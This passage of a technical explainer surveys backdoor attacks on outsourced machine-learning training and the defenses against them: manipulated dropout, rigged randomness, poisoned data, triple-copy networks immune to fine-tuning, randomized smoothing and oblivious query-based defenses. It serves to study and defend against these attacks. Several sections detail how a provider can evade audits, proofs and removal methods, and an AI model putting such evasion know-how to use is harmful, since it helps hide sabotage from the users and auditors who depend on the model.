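The provider can follow every instruction and still cheat by manipulating choices that should be random. *Dropout Attacks* demonstrates this with dropout, a common training technique that sets a randomly chosen share of the network's internal values to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. In the attack, the provider drops the right number of values and handles the rest correctly, but chooses which ones to drop instead of selecting them at random.

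A user who records the inputs and outputs of each operation sees nothing wrong, because an honest run could have dropped the same values by chance. One version of the attack reduced a network's precision on a single class (the share of images given that label that belong to the class) from 81.7% to 47.1% without lowering its overall accuracy. Another version almost completely stopped the network from recognizing its target class.

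These attacks sabotage a model without planting a trigger, and a user who tests each class separately would probably notice the damage. Crude versions also do little harm. When the provider always dropped the first half of each batch of images, accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%.

Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor, described earlier, is more serious. The provider tampers only with the random numbers, so it can still prove that the backdoored model's weights follow from the code, the data and some set of random numbers. Recomputed checkpoints would also match, as would an attested run that reads its random numbers from a file the provider supplies.

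Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to close this gap. The user can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it sampled them properly, or a group of servers can generate them together.

In partially outsourced training, the simplest option is usually for the user to supply the randomness. The user can send a seed of a few dozen digits, and a pseudorandom generator can produce all the billions of random numbers from it. Anyone with the seed can produce the same numbers again. *Dropout Attacks* argues that recording every dropped value would take too many resources, but a user with the seed can work out which values an honest run should have dropped. The seed also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The user should send it only after the provider has committed to any choices it is allowed to make, because otherwise the provider could adapt them to the seed.

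If the provider picks the seed, proving that it ran the generator correctly isn't enough. It could try a million seeds and keep the one whose data order or dropout pattern suits it best. The proof has to show that the provider couldn't influence the result, for instance because the seed also depends on a number the user announced after the provider made its choice.

Generating the numbers together works even if most of the servers are dishonest, as long as at least one is honest:

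1. Each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When all the commitments are in, the servers reveal their strings.
3. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the number of 1s is even and 1 where it is odd.

If two servers pick 0110 and 1011, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as one server picks its string at random, because the others had to commit to theirs before seeing it. A server could still refuse to reveal its string if it dislikes the result, so the rules have to treat a refusal as cheating. The user can act as one of the servers and then doesn't have to trust any of the others.

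### Where the run started

Many training jobs start from a model that someone else has already trained. A proof that covers only the new steps doesn't show that the starting weights are safe. In the RTTD experiments, honest servers passed, as they should have, even when the model they received already contained a backdoor.

For this reason, Jia and colleagues require that a run starting from trained weights come with a log of how those weights were trained, and so on back to a random start. If each log has a 95% chance of passing when everyone is honest, a chain of three logs has about an 86% chance. If the run starts from a large public model, the chain must include a log of that model's original training, which the user may not have.

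### When the provider wrote the program

In fully outsourced training, the provider can commit to a program and a dataset of its own choice, then prove that it produced the model by running the program on the dataset. If the dataset contains stop signs with yellow stickers labelled as speed limit signs, the proof is still valid, because the provider did train on them. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the dataset, so the user can't look for the stickers.

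A provider can prove some useful facts about hidden data, such as that every example belongs to a collection approved by someone the user trusts, but only if the user can state the fact precisely. Nobody knows a general way to check that a program contains no backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues' results suggest that for some models no efficient check exists.

Proofs can still help with hosted models, which the provider may replace after an audit. If the provider commits to the model before the audit and later proves that its answers come from the same model, the user knows the audit still applies. At the speeds *zkLLMPoT* reports, proving every answer from a large language model would be far too slow, but a user could ask for proofs of a few answers, chosen at random after the service has given them.

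### Signed records

A provider can also deliver a signed provenance record, which typically lists who trained the model and when, along with fingerprints of the code, the data and the final weights. The user can then confirm that the file they downloaded is the one the provider signed. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the records show which models the provider says it trained on that dataset. A signed record is also useful in court, because the provider can't easily deny having made it.

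A dishonest provider can sign a false record that lists the user's clean dataset when it trained on a poisoned one. The fingerprint of the final weights will still match the delivered model, because it was computed from the backdoored weights. The record is stronger evidence if protected hardware creates and signs it during training, but the provider still has physical access to the machine that holds the signing key.

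## Can a user remove a backdoor without finding it?

A user can remove any backdoor that exists only in the weights by discarding them and training the same architecture again. This works even on a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A proof of undetectability applies to procedures for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and a user who retrains every model doesn't need to decide. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

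Retraining the model takes as much computation as the original job, so the user needs a method that takes less. Vafa (2026), in the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, distinguishes offline methods, which process the whole model once, from online methods, which process each input as it arrives. Offline methods usually need the weights, while online methods can work with queries alone.

### Retraining only the last layers

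Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts a model to a new task. The user downloads a classifier for US traffic signs, keeps its early layers and retrains the final ones on Swedish signs. This takes much less computation than full training, because the early layers detect edges and shapes that are useful for signs anywhere. The resulting classifier was 25% less accurate on average when the trigger was present.

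The attacker got an effect this large only by strengthening the trigger-detecting units, as described earlier. Accuracy was 23 points lower on triggered signs than on clean ones with this step, and 13 points lower without it. The backdoor survived because the user kept the layers that detect the trigger. The user did retrain the layers that linked the trigger to a chosen class, so the attacker in this scenario accepts any wrong answer.

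### Fine-tuning and pruning

Retraining every layer on clean data can also fail. In the lender's 26-parameter network, the fourth unit outputs zero for every ordinary applicant, so its outgoing weight stays at 20 however long the lender trains on clean examples. Its incoming weights don't change either, because the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero.

Pruning would solve this problem. The user runs clean inputs through the model and deletes the units that hardly respond. Deleting the fourth unit removes the lender's backdoor without changing any ordinary decision.

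In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade this defence by training the backdoor into units that ordinary inputs also use, leaving the inactive units as decoys for the user to delete. They therefore pruned the network and then fine-tuned it, which in some cases reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4%.

Combining pruning and fine-tuning doesn't remove every backdoor. The lender's one-unit network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃), and x₃ is always 0 for ordinary applicants. Pruning the unit would destroy the classifier, and fine-tuning on their data never changes the weight on x₃, because each update to that weight is proportional to x₃, which is 0. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would eventually reduce it, but halving it would take about 140,000 steps with a step size of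 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005.

Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned networks containing their 2026 backdoor, which hides a secret direction under random noise in the fully connected layers. They retrained only those layers, for 20 passes over a clean set of about 390 to 730 images. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after this retraining.

| Images | Network | Attack success before | After 20 passes |
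|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers | ViT-Small | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | ViT-Small | 70.8% | 56.2% |

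Fine-tuning almost entirely removed the backdoor from ResNet-18 on house numbers and the ConvNet on traffic signs. The trigger has some effect even on the reference networks without a backdoor (0.9% and 12.4% in these two cases). But fine-tuning didn't affect the ConvNet's backdoor on CIFAR-10, so a user can't predict from the architecture whether fine-tuning will work. A user who doesn't have the trigger also can't measure whether fine-tuning has worked.

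Accuracy on clean images does not show whether a backdoor is gone. After one pass, the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. Choudhary and colleagues warn that this recovery creates a false sense of security.

A user could remove this backdoor by replacing the fully connected layers with freshly trained ones, because the attack leaves the rest of the network unchanged. But the user would have to guess that the backdoor was in those layers, and a provider could put a different one in the earlier layers.

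### A network that further training can't change

Like the lender's fourth unit, the verifier in a signature backdoor stays inactive on ordinary inputs, so if it ends in a ReLU or a step function, training on clean examples doesn't change its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in their 2022 paper that a provider can make an entire network immune to fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. If every entry is zero, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. By the theorem, for any network of depth d, there is a network of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and has a zero gradient under every loss. The new network is about three times as large.

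To build it, the provider places three copies of the original side by side and adds a final unit that takes a vote. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' answers, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two still decide the result. The copies always agree, so the sum at the final unit is either 0 or 3, and slightly changing the threshold of 3/2 or the weight of one vote doesn't affect the output. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every entry of the gradient is zero.

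This protects the network only against gradient steps. A user who adds random noise to all the weights, or deletes units throughout the network, can alter two copies at once and so change the vote. An immune network is also easy to recognise, because fine-tuning it on new data doesn't change any of its weights.

If the user specified d layers, a structural audit will also find the extra layer that takes the vote. To avoid this, the provider has to train a network with d − 1 layers from the start and use the last specified layer for the vote. The specified layers must also be wide enough to hold three copies of the network. Suppose the user orders layers of 300 units, and each copy has 100 units per layer. The table of weights between two such layers has 90,000 entries, but the copies use only 3 × 100 × 100 = 30,000 of them. The other 60,000 are exactly zero, and each of the remaining values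 appears three times, which anyone who looked at the weights would find suspicious.

### Averaging over noisy copies

A user who can only send queries can add random noise to an input many times, ask the model about each noisy copy, and average the answers. This is called randomized smoothing. For a model h whose output lies between −1 and 1, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

where each entry of t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

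Suppose a trigger moves an input from x to x′, and let r be the distance between them (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and those of x′ form an identical cloud around x′. If r is much smaller than σ, the clouds almost coincide, so the user averages over nearly the same inputs in both cases. The share of one cloud that doesn't overlap with the other is at most about 0.4r/σ. Answers on that share can differ by at most 2, so

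|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 0.8r/σ

With a trigger of size 1 and σ = 10, the average moves by at most 0.08, so the decision can flip only if the average was already within 0.08 of zero. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a looser bound, with a constant of 3.8 instead of 0.8. The bound holds regardless of how the provider built the model.

For classifiers, Vafa presents a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, no change smaller than

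R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. If 99% of the copies agree, R is 2.33σ. If only 84% agree, R is about σ, so the noise has to be at least as large as the trigger.

Noise also hides the information that the model needs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1. When 99% of the noisy copies agree, σ = 0.43 is enough to protect against that change, but this is already heavy noise for a picture. Choudhary and colleagues' trigger changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 24/255, so its size can reach 24/255 × √3,072 ≈ 5.2. To guarantee protection at the same level of agreement, the user would need a σ of about 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white. An ordinary classifier would probably recognise very little in such an image.

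Goldwasser and colleagues bound the loss of accuracy under two assumptions. The inputs must be spread evenly over some region, and the correct answer must change by at most L times the distance between two inputs. For inputs with d entries, smoothing then adds at most

2Lσ√d

to the average error. The factor √d appears because noise in every entry moves the whole input by about σ√d. A user who doubts these assumptions can simply measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data.

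The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the input, but the user has to make that many for every prediction. By Goldwasser and colleagues' formula, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740 queries, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 74,000.

Much less noise than the guarantee requires may disrupt some triggers. Noise of a single brightness level would scramble a signature hidden in the lowest bits of an image. But a provider who expects noise can add an error-correcting code that lets the verifier recover the signature from a noisy copy. More generally, a provider who knows σ can choose a trigger too large for that level of noise to disrupt. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the user may be able to detect such large changes in other ways. A person can easily see a sticker on a road sign, for example, but nobody is checking a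 car's camera images for stickers.

Smoothing fails completely if the provider has corrupted every input in a neighbourhood. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that outsources a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The provider keeps a secret list of favoured people, and the model approves whatever they submit. All the noisy copies of a favoured person's return get the same wrong answer, so their average is wrong too.

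### Using the structure of the task

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this problem by asking about random inputs far from the one that matters. Vafa, one of its authors, explains the idea with a calculator that gets some sums wrong. A user who wants 595 + 1431, and worries that this particular sum is one of them, can pick a random number r and calculate

(595 + r) + (1431 − r)

With r = 212, this becomes 807 + 1219. The user repeats the calculation with other values of r and takes the most common answer. Someone who rigged the calculator for 595 + 1431 can't predict which sums the user will try.

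For machine-learning models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the final answer to be practically the same whichever accurate model the provider delivered. Meeting this standard depends on the delivered model being accurate on average, which the user can test, and on the correct answers following a known kind of rule, which the user has to assume and may not be able to check.

The simplest case in Vafa's lecture is a polynomial of degree d in exact arithmetic on a finite set of numbers. The model may be wrong on up to 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs. To get the answer for an input x\*, the user picks a random direction b and queries the model at d + 1 points, x\* + b, x\* + 2b and so on. Each point on its own is completely random, so the chance that any of the d + 1 answers is wrong is at most 1/3. The correct answers along this line follow a polynomial in one variable, and d + 1 points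 are enough to calculate its value at x\*. The user repeats this and takes the most common result. For d = 2, each round takes three queries and the method tolerates errors on 11% of inputs.

Most models work with real numbers and are only approximately right, and extending a line magnifies small errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues start with tasks where the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of n inputs plus a constant. The user picks two random points on a line with x\* and extends the line through the model's two answers to x\*. The user repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries depends on how much confidence the user wants, not on n. The user needs no labelled data, whereas training from scratch would take examples roughly in proportion to n.

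The method needs an extremely accurate model. In a ball of radius 1 with 100 dimensions, half the volume is more than 0.993 from the centre. If x\* is the centre, both random points are usually close to the surface and only about 0.01 apart, so the user has to extend the line by about 100 times that distance to reach x\*. To get within δ of the right answer, the method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on almost all inputs. The provider can still control the answer within δ. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a second method uses some labelled examples to remove any systematic bias, and reduces the growth in error from roughly n to roughly n^0.9.

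For polynomials of degree d in n inputs, the number of queries grows in proportion to d, but errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients, and the method needs only four queries per round to get one answer, but the model would have to be accurate to roughly one part in a billion.

The strongest result is a method that builds a complete clean model for tasks with yes/no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of "yes" inputs in some group is odd or even. The method assumes that the correct rule is close to a sum of parities whose weights are all at least τ in size. If the delivered model's average error is small enough, each of these parities must also have a weight of at least τ/2 in the model, whatever backdoor the provider added. The Goldreich–Levin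 algorithm finds these parities by querying the model, and the user then re-estimates their weights from labelled examples.

This covers decision trees of depth up to about log₂ n, or six for 100 inputs. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples alone, so an untrusted model can save the user work. But the model's error must be at most on the order of 1/n², or about one mistake in 10,000 for 100 inputs.

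All of these results assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Photographs and loan applications are not spread this way, and nobody has a simple formula for recognising a stop sign. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. A related 2024 paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues reverses some of the assumptions. In their setting, the attacker chooses the task, the input to protect is random, and the defender can read the weights. They found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

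### What the user can still do in each arrangement

| Method | Weights in hand | Sealed file | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Removes weight backdoors at full cost | Not possible | Not possible |
| Fine-tuning and pruning | Unreliable | Not possible | Not possible |
| Averaging over noisy copies | Stops small triggers | Stops small triggers | Only if the provider doesn't adapt |
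| Using the task's structure | Works for some simple tasks | Works for some simple tasks | Only if the provider doesn't adapt |

The two query methods also help users who have the weights. Retraining doesn't remove a backdoor from the architecture, but the query methods treat the model as a black box, so they work whether the backdoor is in the weights, the architecture or the compiler.

On a hosted service, the provider can defeat both query methods, because the proofs assume that every query goes to the same fixed function. A provider that receives hundreds of noisy copies of one input can average them to recover the trigger, then give every copy the wrong answer. In the linear method, the user never sends x\*, but the lines through the pairs of queries all meet at x\*, so the provider could calculate it. Mixing the queries for many different inputs would make this harder, but the proofs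 still wouldn't apply.

The provable methods also require the user to know what form the correct rule takes. A user who hires a provider for its expertise may be paying it partly to find that out.
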